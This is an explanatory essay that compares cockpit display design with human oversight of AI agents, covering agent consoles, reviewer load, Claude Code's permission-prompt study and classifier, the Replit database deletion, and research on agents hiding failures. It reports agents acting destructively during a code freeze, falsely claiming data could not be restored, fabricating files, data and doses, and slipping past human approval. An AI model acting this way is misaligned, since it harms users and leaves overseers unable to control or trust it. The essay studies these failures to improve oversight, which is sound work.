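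Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates by telling reviewers to look for bugs. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a small change an 85% chance of working. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, explaining that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output, and the change did fail. A developer can check an explanation like that directly, which makes it more useful than either percentage.

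Tasks also fail for reasons that call for different responses. As Sánchez notes, an agent may not find the right document, may misread it, or may combine the facts incorrectly. Suppose the payment-card agent has an 80% chance of having understood "expired", a 90% chance of having found every file that uses the expiry date, and a 95% chance of having written the code without a slip. If these are independent, the chance that everything is right is:

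0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 68%

Swapping the 80% and the 95% would leave the total the same but change the developer's next step. The developer would ask whoever runs the shop to settle doubt about the meaning of "expired", and run more tests to settle doubt about the code. A model would usually do better to report the largest doubt first, with how to check it, and then the overall figure. Aviation also splits up navigation error, with separate checks for the position, the steering and the stored path.

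## One screen for several AI agents

A developer who runs six agents at once has to follow results, requests and reports of uncertainty from all of them, and these can arrive in any order. Several companies now offer a console that shows all of a person's agents in one window. This is the closest AI counterpart to a design eye position, because it gives the operator one place to look and the designer one screen to lay out.

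OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* describes the app as "a command center for agents", and Google's *Agent Manager* describes a window from which a person can "oversee dozens of agents simultaneously". Whether anyone can oversee dozens depends on what the window shows and how much attention each agent needs.

### What three consoles show

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which shares its name with the older model in the highlighting experiment. Each task runs in its own thread, a session that holds the developer's instructions and everything the agent does in response. OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes the console as it was before the company merged it into the ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026.

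Google's Antigravity launched in November 2025 with a similar console, the Agent Manager. AI Engineer's page on a 2025 conference talk describes an inbox that collected requests that needed the developer's response, such as approval for a command. The third console comes from Athena Intelligence, whose agent can send emails and take other actions for office workers. The company's *Inbox* describes one list of sessions that need action and another of sessions the user has chosen to follow.

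| | Visible while the console is open | Appears on an event | Needs a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Projects and the current thread | Notification that a task has finished or needs approval | Other threads, the command line, a detailed view of code changes |
| Antigravity, 2025 version | List of agent conversations | Request in the inbox, with a system notification | An agent's messages, task status and plans |
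| Athena | Sessions that need action or that the user follows | New entry when the agent pauses for approval, notification when a followed session ends | Details of a session |

All three designs have a permanent list of agents and interrupt the operator when an agent needs permission. The operator usually has to open an agent's session to find out what the agent has done.

Codex also lets the developer open a thread in a small window that stays on top of other programs. The developer can put this window wherever they are already looking, whereas a pilot has to turn to a fixed cockpit display. This works well for one agent, but six such windows would cover the developer's work.

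The layouts are also changing quickly. Real Python's *Google Antigravity* explains that Antigravity 2.0, which Google released in May 2026, made the console a separate desktop app. Less than two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced the Codex merger. One user asked on OpenAI's forum, *How do I show the live Codex task-progress view*?, after failing to find in the merged app the live panel they had relied on to see elapsed time, current activity and commands. Cockpit layouts change slowly, partly so that pilots don't have to search for displays they rely on.

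### Codex, item by item

The FAA's criteria for part-time display let a designer hide a reading if the crew can operate safely without seeing it constantly, it appears automatically when it matters, and the crew can call it up. Four items from a Codex thread show how a console might meet these criteria.

A short label for each agent's goal should always be on screen. A developer with one agent can remember what it is doing, but with six, a message such as "two tests failed" means little without a label like "expired cards" beside it. The full plan can stay hidden until the developer wants it. Codex has a task sidebar that can show the plan, sources and a summary of the work.

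The agent's current step is a good candidate for part-time display, because operators don't need to see at all times which file an agent is reading. But it should appear when something is abnormal, such as when the agent has run the same failing command ten times. The notifications OpenAI describes are for finished tasks and approvals, so an agent stuck in a loop might not trigger one. An unusually long run alerted some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, but a long run is harder to notice when five other agents are running.

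An agent's last irreversible action is the item that most deserves to stay visible. Codex can give each agent its own copy of the project's files, known as a worktree, so the developer can usually discard a bad edit. But discarding the copy can't undo a sent email or restore a deleted customer record. OpenAI warns that Codex can affect things outside the project when it operates other programs on the computer, and advises users to keep such tasks narrow. The documentation doesn't describe a separate place on the screen for these actions. One permanent line per agent would be enough. It would read "none" until the agent took an irreversible action, and ordinary software could fill it in by recording certain commands.

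A screen doesn't need a permanent indicator for an agent's blocked state, as long as the indicator reliably attracts attention when it appears. By default, Codex sends notifications only while its window is in the background, so a developer reading one thread in the app gets no notification when another stops for approval. The developer can change this setting, but the default works only if someone with the window open can see what matters in it.

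Users have complained about this item. In *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, HanakoAbsed wrote that the approval button could appear small and low on the screen, so people might think a blocked agent was still working. In *Feature Request*, an Antigravity user described digging through project folders to find paused agents and asked for a single list of them. These individual complaints do not show how common the problem is, but a designer could find the fault they describe by checking the FAA's criteria.

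A status can also be wrong. Mercer's *Codex Subagents Stuck on Working?* describes finished subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task) that reappeared as "Working" after the user restarted the app. On one affected Windows version, opening a subagent and going back corrected the label. This is misleading information in the FAA's sense, because the label gives no sign that it is wrong.

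### How many agents one person can manage

Researchers who study people supervising several robots use an estimate called fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person must then spend on it:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a coding agent can run for 12 minutes unattended and then needs 3 minutes of the developer's time:

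(12 ÷ 3) + 1 = 5

While the first agent runs for 12 minutes, the developer can spend 3 minutes on each of four others before returning to the first. The "+ 1" counts the first agent.

Five is an upper limit. The developer spends all 15 minutes of each cycle on the agents, which leaves no time for their own work or for an agent that has gone badly wrong. The calculation also assumes that the developer can switch between agents instantly. If it takes 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing and read what has changed, each visit takes 5 minutes:

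(12 ÷ 5) + 1 = 3.4

The developer can now manage three agents. Two minutes may be optimistic, given how early Bainbridge's plant operators came in before a shift.

Agents also spend time waiting. They do not finish at even intervals, and if five stop together and each needs 3 minutes, the last waits 12 minutes for its turn. Others wait because nobody has noticed that they have finished. One way to allow for this is to add the waiting time to the interaction time, since the agent makes no progress during either. With an average wait of 4 minutes, the estimate becomes:

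12 ÷ (3 + 2 + 4) + 1 ≈ 2.3

The developer could start more agents during those waits, but the new agents would soon be waiting too. In *Notification when Codex web finishes a task*, a user who runs jobs in parallel reported often taking 15 minutes or more to notice that a task had finished. A 15-minute wait would reduce the estimate to 1.6, so a reliable notification could help more than a faster agent.

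By the same formula, a person managing Google's "dozens of agents", say 24, at 3 minutes each would need each one to run unattended for 69 minutes. That is plausible, because OpenAI says its agent ChatGPT Work can stay with a complex project for hours. But an agent that works longer usually produces more to check. If a two-hour run needs 30 minutes of review, one person can again manage five agents.

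A developer can reach a high fan-out more easily by shortening reviews. Cutting each review from 3 minutes to 30 seconds would let the developer manage 25 of the original agents, according to the formula. Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, so 30 seconds of skimming counts as a successful interaction if the agent then carries on.

### Saturation before failure

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce work faster than people can properly review it. Reviewers begin to trust the output, stop forming their own view of the task, and may eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, their report for an Australian government department, argues that all this can happen long before any particular failure gets past them.

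Suppose a developer approves 50 changes a day, and one change in 500 contains a serious mistake. If the developer stops reading the changes, the first serious mistake will get through after about ten working days on average, and its effects may take longer to appear. Until then, the developer's results will look the same as those of a colleague who reads every line, except that the developer will have supervised more agents.

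A company therefore cannot conclude that its oversight is working just because there have been no accidents. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long the reviewer spends on each request and how often the reviewer overrules the agent. None of these measures is conclusive. A low rate of overruling, for example, could mean that the reviewer is inattentive or that the agent is good.

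A more direct test is to plant known errors in the agents' work and count how many the reviewer catches. If a developer catches nine out of ten while supervising two agents but only five while supervising six, the company has found the problem without waiting for an accident. For errors taken from past work, Reid and colleagues suggest first having people judge the cases with plenty of time, then comparing their judgments with what reviewers catch under a normal load.

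The report also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with lower limits for riskier work. If the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This rule seems right to me, but it conflicts with the main reason for buying a console, which is to get more work out of each person. A company could reduce the conflict by letting software approve low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, which the report also recommends.

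The case for saturation rests on older research on automation, not on measurements of people using these consoles. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to find its own limit. The argument is still persuasive because it assumes only that agents are usually right and that people pay less attention to things that are usually right.

### Faults between agents

A console with one row per agent can also hide a fault that spans several agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which four agents were organising an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A version of Claude Sonnet then looked for the list and created an empty file whose name suggested it was the real one. After that, every agent that found the file treated it as evidence that the list existed.

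The agents searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. A console could have shown all four agents as "working" throughout, and their agreement would have looked reassuring.

Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, which would have marked this one as an empty file that one of the agents had created. They also recommend a diagram of how information passes between agents. The diagram would probably help more than another column in the list, because the operator could see that all four agents were relying on the same file.

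### One aircraft or many tasks

The two pilots of an airliner fly the same aircraft, so when they compare altitude readings, they are comparing measurements of the same quantity. An air traffic controller handles many aircraft at once but can still describe each of them by altitude, speed and heading.

AI agents on one console have no such common set of readings, because each has its own task and vocabulary. "Done" may mean that tests passed, a hotel accepted a booking, or a draft is ready to read. An operator of six different agents therefore cannot find a faulty one the way a pilot can find a faulty engine, by looking along a row of readings for the one that differs.

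Some items apply to every agent, such as how long it has been running, whether it is blocked and its last irreversible action. These help the operator decide which agent to look at next, but are little help in judging whether the work is right. Reid and colleagues suggest a fixed form for the tasks agents pass to one another, with fields for the objective, sender, receiver and relevant context. That would make reports easier to scan, although an agent could still fill in a field wrongly.

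The cockpit's approach works much better when the agents have similar jobs. Forty agents booking hotel rooms could share a table with columns for price, dates and parking, and a room at ten times the usual price would stand out. The operator would also have less to re-learn when switching agents, which raises the fan-out. A company that wants one person to supervise many agents would therefore do well to try forty similar tasks before six unrelated ones.

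## Asking a person to approve each action: the Claude Code permission study

Many of the interruptions that reach a console are an agent's requests for permission to run a command, which a person must approve or reject. These requests are meant to prevent the agent from doing anything dangerous without someone's agreement. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published an experiment on how well this works. Participants approved a dangerous command 86% of the time.

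### What a permission prompt shows

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The documentation from Anthropic shows the prompt for running a project's tests. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and four options:

- yes
- yes, and don't ask again about this kind of command
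- yes, and switch to automatic review
- no

Commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, normally run without an approval prompt. Developers can also write rules that allow certain commands, block them, or always require approval for them.

The prompt for running tests is easy to judge, but many others are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Like a cockpit display that shows only the position of a switch, the prompt leaves the developer to work out what the system will do.

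### The experiment

For the study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

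Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate AI model called a classifier reviews actions before they run. It published the totals and the cases where the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

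The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Six catches are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a person clicking through prompts is a poor backup for the classifier.

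Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But testers missed about 83% even at the start, so fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the failure. They may already have had a habit of clicking "yes", or the prompts may have been hard to read.

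Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command would appear. If faster workers were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

### What a test on someone else's project can show

The testers had no customers or code of their own to lose. A developer would probably read a command more carefully if it named their own company's database, and would be more likely to recognise the name. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts in their real work, and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

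The 13.6% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how developers perform at work. The comparison with the classifier is more reliable, because developers would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier.

The classifier may also do worse outside the study, where dangerous commands are often less obvious. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

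Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

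Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and reports that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. A repeat of the study by an outside group, with developers working on their own code, would be very useful.

### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of carelessness because most commands are safe. How often users avoid the prompts is stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

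Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Claude Code can research a task and write a plan before it edits anything, and the developer then approves the plan or asks for changes.

A plan is easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language. If the payment-card agent plans to reject cards from the first day of their expiry month, a developer who knows the shop will see the mistake. The same developer could approve thirty commands that carry out the plan and not notice anything wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve. Most prompts show only a one-line command, which gives people the least information.

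Rejecting a plan also takes little effort and doesn't imply that the plan is dangerous. The option in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", and developers may choose it because they prefer another design. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore exaggerates the difference in attention. A fairer test would plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people noticed.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to still supervise the agent, but in a different way. They may have learned that they are better at noticing when the work is going in the wrong direction than at judging one command at a time.

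### Four dangerous commands in 2,000

Suppose a developer's agents produce 2,000 prompts over several weeks, and four of the commands are dangerous. To find how many a reviewer would catch on average, multiply four by the catch rate:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person early in a session | 17% | 0.68 | 3.32 |
| Person, average | 13.6% | 0.54 | 3.46 |
| Person after 50 prompts | 5% | 0.20 | 3.80 |
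| Classifier | 89% | 3.56 | 0.44 |

If each catch is independent, the average person has a 56% chance of missing all four dangerous commands (0.864⁴). The classifier has a 63% chance of catching all four (0.89⁴), which leaves a 37% chance that at least one gets through.

The classifier also blocks some safe commands. In the March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. At that rate, it would block about eight of the 1,996 safe commands here, along with three or four dangerous ones. Even though it allows 99.6% of safe commands, most of its blocks would be mistakes, as happens with any check for something very rare.

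Anthropic reduced these mistakes by splitting the check into two stages. A fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions, which would be about 170 of the safe commands in this example. A slower stage then rechecks the flagged actions and clears most of them, but it also clears some dangerous ones.

A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent learns the reason and tries a safer method. A company could instead send every block to a person. The developer would then see about 12 prompts instead of 2,000, and each would be much more worth reading, because nearly one in three would involve a real danger instead of one in 500.

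### What false alarms do to people

If a prompt on each of those 2,000 commands counted as an alarm, 99.8% of the alarms would be false. Hospitals have a similar problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and nurses in intensive care faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day. It also cites studies that found a "cry-wolf" effect, in which false alarms slowed the response to real ones.

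People also overlook rare things they are actively searching for. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed a target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the searches, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. A developer reading prompts faces both problems, since nearly all the prompts are false alarms and dangerous commands are rare.

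In 2007 the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find how reliable an automated aid must be before it helps. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the FAA, describes their method. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one, scored each by whether the aid had helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to help at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Rein and colleagues used a somewhat different set of studies and a finer measure of benefit, and got 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%.

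It is tempting to apply the 70% threshold to permission prompts, but the definition of reliability gets in the way:

reliability = (real dangers flagged + safe cases left alone) ÷ all cases

A system that asks about all 2,000 commands has a reliability of 4 ÷ 2,000, or 0.2%. A system that never asks has a reliability of 1,996 ÷ 2,000, or 99.8%, even though it catches nothing. Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with software that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts. The software passed or failed depending on how many uneventful pairs of aircraft they counted. The share of alarms that are real would be more useful to a developer, but the researchers could not establish a threshold for it.

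False alarms do not always make people stop responding. Wickens, Rice and colleagues studied 497 alerts at five facilities in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert appeared.

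The controllers were already watching the traffic, so they did not depend on the alert to tell them what was happening. That may be why a 47% false-alert rate did so little harm in air traffic control. A developer who returns to a waiting prompt after twenty minutes does not know what has been happening, which suggests that helping developers follow the task could matter as much as cutting the number of prompts.

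### Replacing the reviewer or supporting them

Anthropic responded by moving routine review from people to a classifier, in a setting called auto mode. It made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and auto mode is now the starting mode on every plan for newer versions used in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot affect its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the person has to approve actions again.

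An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account, and the classifier blocked the command. A tired person could easily have approved it, since the employee had asked Claude to set up access.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to constant prompts, an AI reviewer that users may have little or no control over. Claude Code users do have some control, because auto mode still prompts them about a command if a rule requires it.

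Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers use) themselves. This is sensible because an error there can do serious damage and the classifier misses some dangers. But the study gives little reason to think an ordinary prompt would be enough, since testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session. A developer approving a production change would probably need to see which data it affects and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that the prompt show whether an action is recoverable.

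Mitchell and colleagues want to change the conditions in which people review. They argue that overseeing agents erodes the attention and skill it requires, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop. If a company trains its next model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

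One of the study's proposed remedies is batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the person then checks all the changes together. For the payment-card agent, this might mean one review of everything that affects expiry dates, which would give the developer some of the context that makes plans easier to judge. Batch review works only for actions that someone can undo, because a person needs to review an action like deleting a customer record before it happens.

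Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. The Claude Code figures give a rough idea of how much this could help. A break that fully restored a tester's attention might raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, but the tester would still miss more than three of the four dangerous commands on average.

Like Reid and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting test errors, and they suggest that a miss could trigger a break or retraining. Planted errors are probably better for measuring attention than for improving it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over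 having two people check each image. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge the reviewers' performance.

Besides the argument that people will adapt to agents, Mitchell and colleagues consider two objections:

- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but reply that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely study them closely, and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session.
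- **Better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences will not achieve it if the people giving the feedback are too tired to judge well.

The reply about tools is right about explanations, but auto mode shortens the review session instead of making it easier to bear. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks only for properties that require no judgement. Anthropic's classifier goes further, because it has to judge whether the user really agreed to an action.

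The evidence supports Anthropic's position on single commands, but its study does not test batch review or whether people would notice that an agent had misunderstood the task. A change that wrongly rejects valid cards might contain no dangerous command, so the classifier might let it through. Checking for such mistakes is a better use of a developer's attention than repeatedly approving `npm test`.

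### Adjusting review to the operator's load

Conklin and colleagues propose deciding what a person reviews based partly on how busy that person is. Most systems that choose cases for human review use only the risk of each case, as if the reviewer always had the same capacity.

Their example is a submarine technician who handles weapons systems and also monitors security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. The submarine's own instruments indicate how busy the technician is likely to be. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, would count as high load. The system would then choose one of four levels of review for each alert:

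- handle it automatically and keep a record
- have the technician check the single riskiest step
- have the technician check the AI system's full reasoning
- send it to a team on shore, if the submarine can communicate

When the technician's workload is high, the system holds back low-value alerts. It separately estimates how exposed the submarine is to attack, so that the technician still hears about serious threats. It also keeps every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly sends the technician some cases it could have handled itself, to prevent automation bias.

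Conklin and colleagues have not tested the system with people. Its central claim is that conditions on board predict how well a person reviews. They describe this as a hypothesis and say the thresholds need calibrating.

Software for a coding agent could count the prompts a developer has answered and the agents waiting, in place of measuring periscope depth. Some evidence supports counting prompts, since testers in the Claude Code study caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. The response to high load should differ, because a submarine crew may have to act at once, while a coding agent can usually hold an irreversible command until the developer has rested.

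## An agent's report of its own work: the Replit database deletion

A permission prompt lets the operator judge an action before it happens. Afterwards, the operator usually depends on the agent to report what it did. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had spent nine days "vibe coding" a web app for a database of business contacts, that is, describing the software in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write it. His posts on X and his screenshots of the agent's messages are the main source for what happened.

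### What Lemkin saw

Lemkin had problems with the agent before the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a post in which he complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had lied about a unit test (a check on one small part of a program).

Lemkin had also told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr says it gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters, though The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) connects those warnings to a different complaint, about a database the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so it existed only as text for the agent to read. Lemkin also had not realised that the app's test version shared a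 database with the live one.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the live database. He seems to have suspected this before the agent reported it. When he asked, the agent confirmed the deletion. It also told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, so Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not help. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

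Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called the deletion unacceptable. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Masad wrote that Replit had backups and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. Replit began separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Lemkin lost no revenue because the app was not yet in commercial use.

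### Confirmed facts and the agent's word

Most retellings mix what other people confirmed with what the agent wrote about itself:

| What the agent wrote | What else supports it |
|---|---|
| It deleted the live database | Masad confirmed that it had deleted live data |
| It removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies | SaaStr later gave the same figures |
| It ran the command `npm run db:push` without permission | Press reports rest on the agent's messages |
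| It "panicked" when database queries returned nothing | Nothing beyond the agent's own explanation |
| A rollback could not restore the data | False, because the rollback worked |

The agent's admission was correct, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed in nearly the same words. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that language models affirm what users say more often than other people do, so a leading question is a poor way to find out what an agent did.

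The explanation that the agent "panicked" is harder to assess. A model asked for a reason will usually produce one, so the explanation may sound like a confession without being accurate. The next section considers how often such reasons are faithful. Masad promised a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened, which suggests that Replit did not consider the agent's account conclusive. At Lemkin's request, the agent also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100, although a rollback reversed the loss. It is unclear what a lower score, such as 60, would have meant.

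Published accounts then repeated some of the agent's mistakes. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed and that the AI's "own logs" confirmed this. The evidence appears to have been screenshots of the agent's messages, which are not logs in the usual sense because the agent wrote them. An incident summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), labelled as AI-generated, says the agent fabricated data to cover up the deletion and refers to "permanent data loss". But Lemkin complained about fake data before the deletion, and he got his records back.

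Reports differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company report credits Replit. The difference may only be in wording, since Lemkin used a Replit feature.

### Why an altimeter is different

A simple altimeter contains a sealed capsule that expands as the outside air pressure falls. A linkage turns this movement into a height on the dial. The reading can be wrong. For example, if ice blocks the opening that lets in outside air, it stays near the height at which the blockage happened. But that error has a physical cause that pilots can learn to recognise, and the reading doesn't change to match what they expect.

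The agent's statement about recovery had no similar connection to Replit's backups. A language model writes a report from its training and the text it has been given, such as instructions, messages from the user and the output of commands. If none of that covers the state of the backups, the model can still write a fluent sentence about them. Masad's point about missing documents suggests that the agent guessed. To Lemkin, the guess would have looked the same as a conclusion the agent had reached after trying a rollback that failed. The statement was therefore misleading information in the FAA's sense, at least until he tried the rollback himself.

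The claim was also easy to check. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as reversing database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known what he has since learned about AI.

The agent was also reporting on damage it had caused, which goes against the FAA's advice to keep the means of indicating a fault independent of the fault's cause. A single misunderstanding can corrupt both the action and the report. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes a database is empty may decide it is safe to overwrite, and then report that no data were lost.

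### Research on concealed failure

One incident cannot show how often agents do this. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested it by breaking agents' tools and reading their final reports. They call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. They define it as:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

Here Φ is 1 if the task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. The inequality therefore holds only when the report indicates success and the full record of the agent's actions shows failure. The definition does not require intent to deceive, so it also covers an agent that has misunderstood its own results.

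Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks of five types, in fields such as medicine, economics and law. The users' instructions were ordinary and never encouraged the agent to lie. The table shows how often the agents concealed each problem:

| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
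| The file lacks the necessary information | Answering as if it were there | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one sits beside it | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| The agent has no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.1% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting that it is missing | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

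When the file did not exist, agents wrote a fake version and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases on average. An agent counted as honest if its answer or the file contained any hint that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote fake files too, but always labelled them in this test, so it scored 0%.

The records show that some agents had evidence of a failure before they wrote their reports. One agent searched for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and its log read "Dose found: None". The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to check the log, where the problem was immediately obvious.

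Guo and colleagues made sure that the requested task could not succeed, so these rates do not estimate how often agents conceal failures in everyday work. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The results are better evidence that ordinary faults, such as a missing file, can lead agents to conceal failures without anyone trying to induce dishonesty.

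To try to reduce concealment, Guo and colleagues reran some of the tasks on three of the worst-affected models, telling them not to guess and to report anything abnormal. Concealment fell from 64% to 25% in one model, from 83% to 50% in another and from 78% to 30% in the third. Guo and colleagues call these reductions "limited" in their abstract. That seems a little harsh for an extra instruction, but an operator could hardly rely on an agent that still hid a quarter of its failures.

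Another result suggests a risk in fixed report layouts. Many tasks required an answer in a set format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for the other two. They think the format pressured the agents to supply an answer. A form for agents should therefore always allow an entry such as "could not read the file", the equivalent of a cockpit failure flag.

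Guo and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the behaviour. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and a tool failure often reaches the model as one short line of text, which the model can treat as a minor setback. If they are right, making errors more prominent to the agent might help as much as making them more prominent to the operator.

### What developers ask models to report

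OpenAI has written rules on some of this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

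Versions of the Spec from 2025 had more specific rules for reports. Models were supposed to disclose serious side effects, ideally before as well as after causing them, admit when they had not done what the user asked, and point out their own earlier mistakes. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counted as a form of lying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

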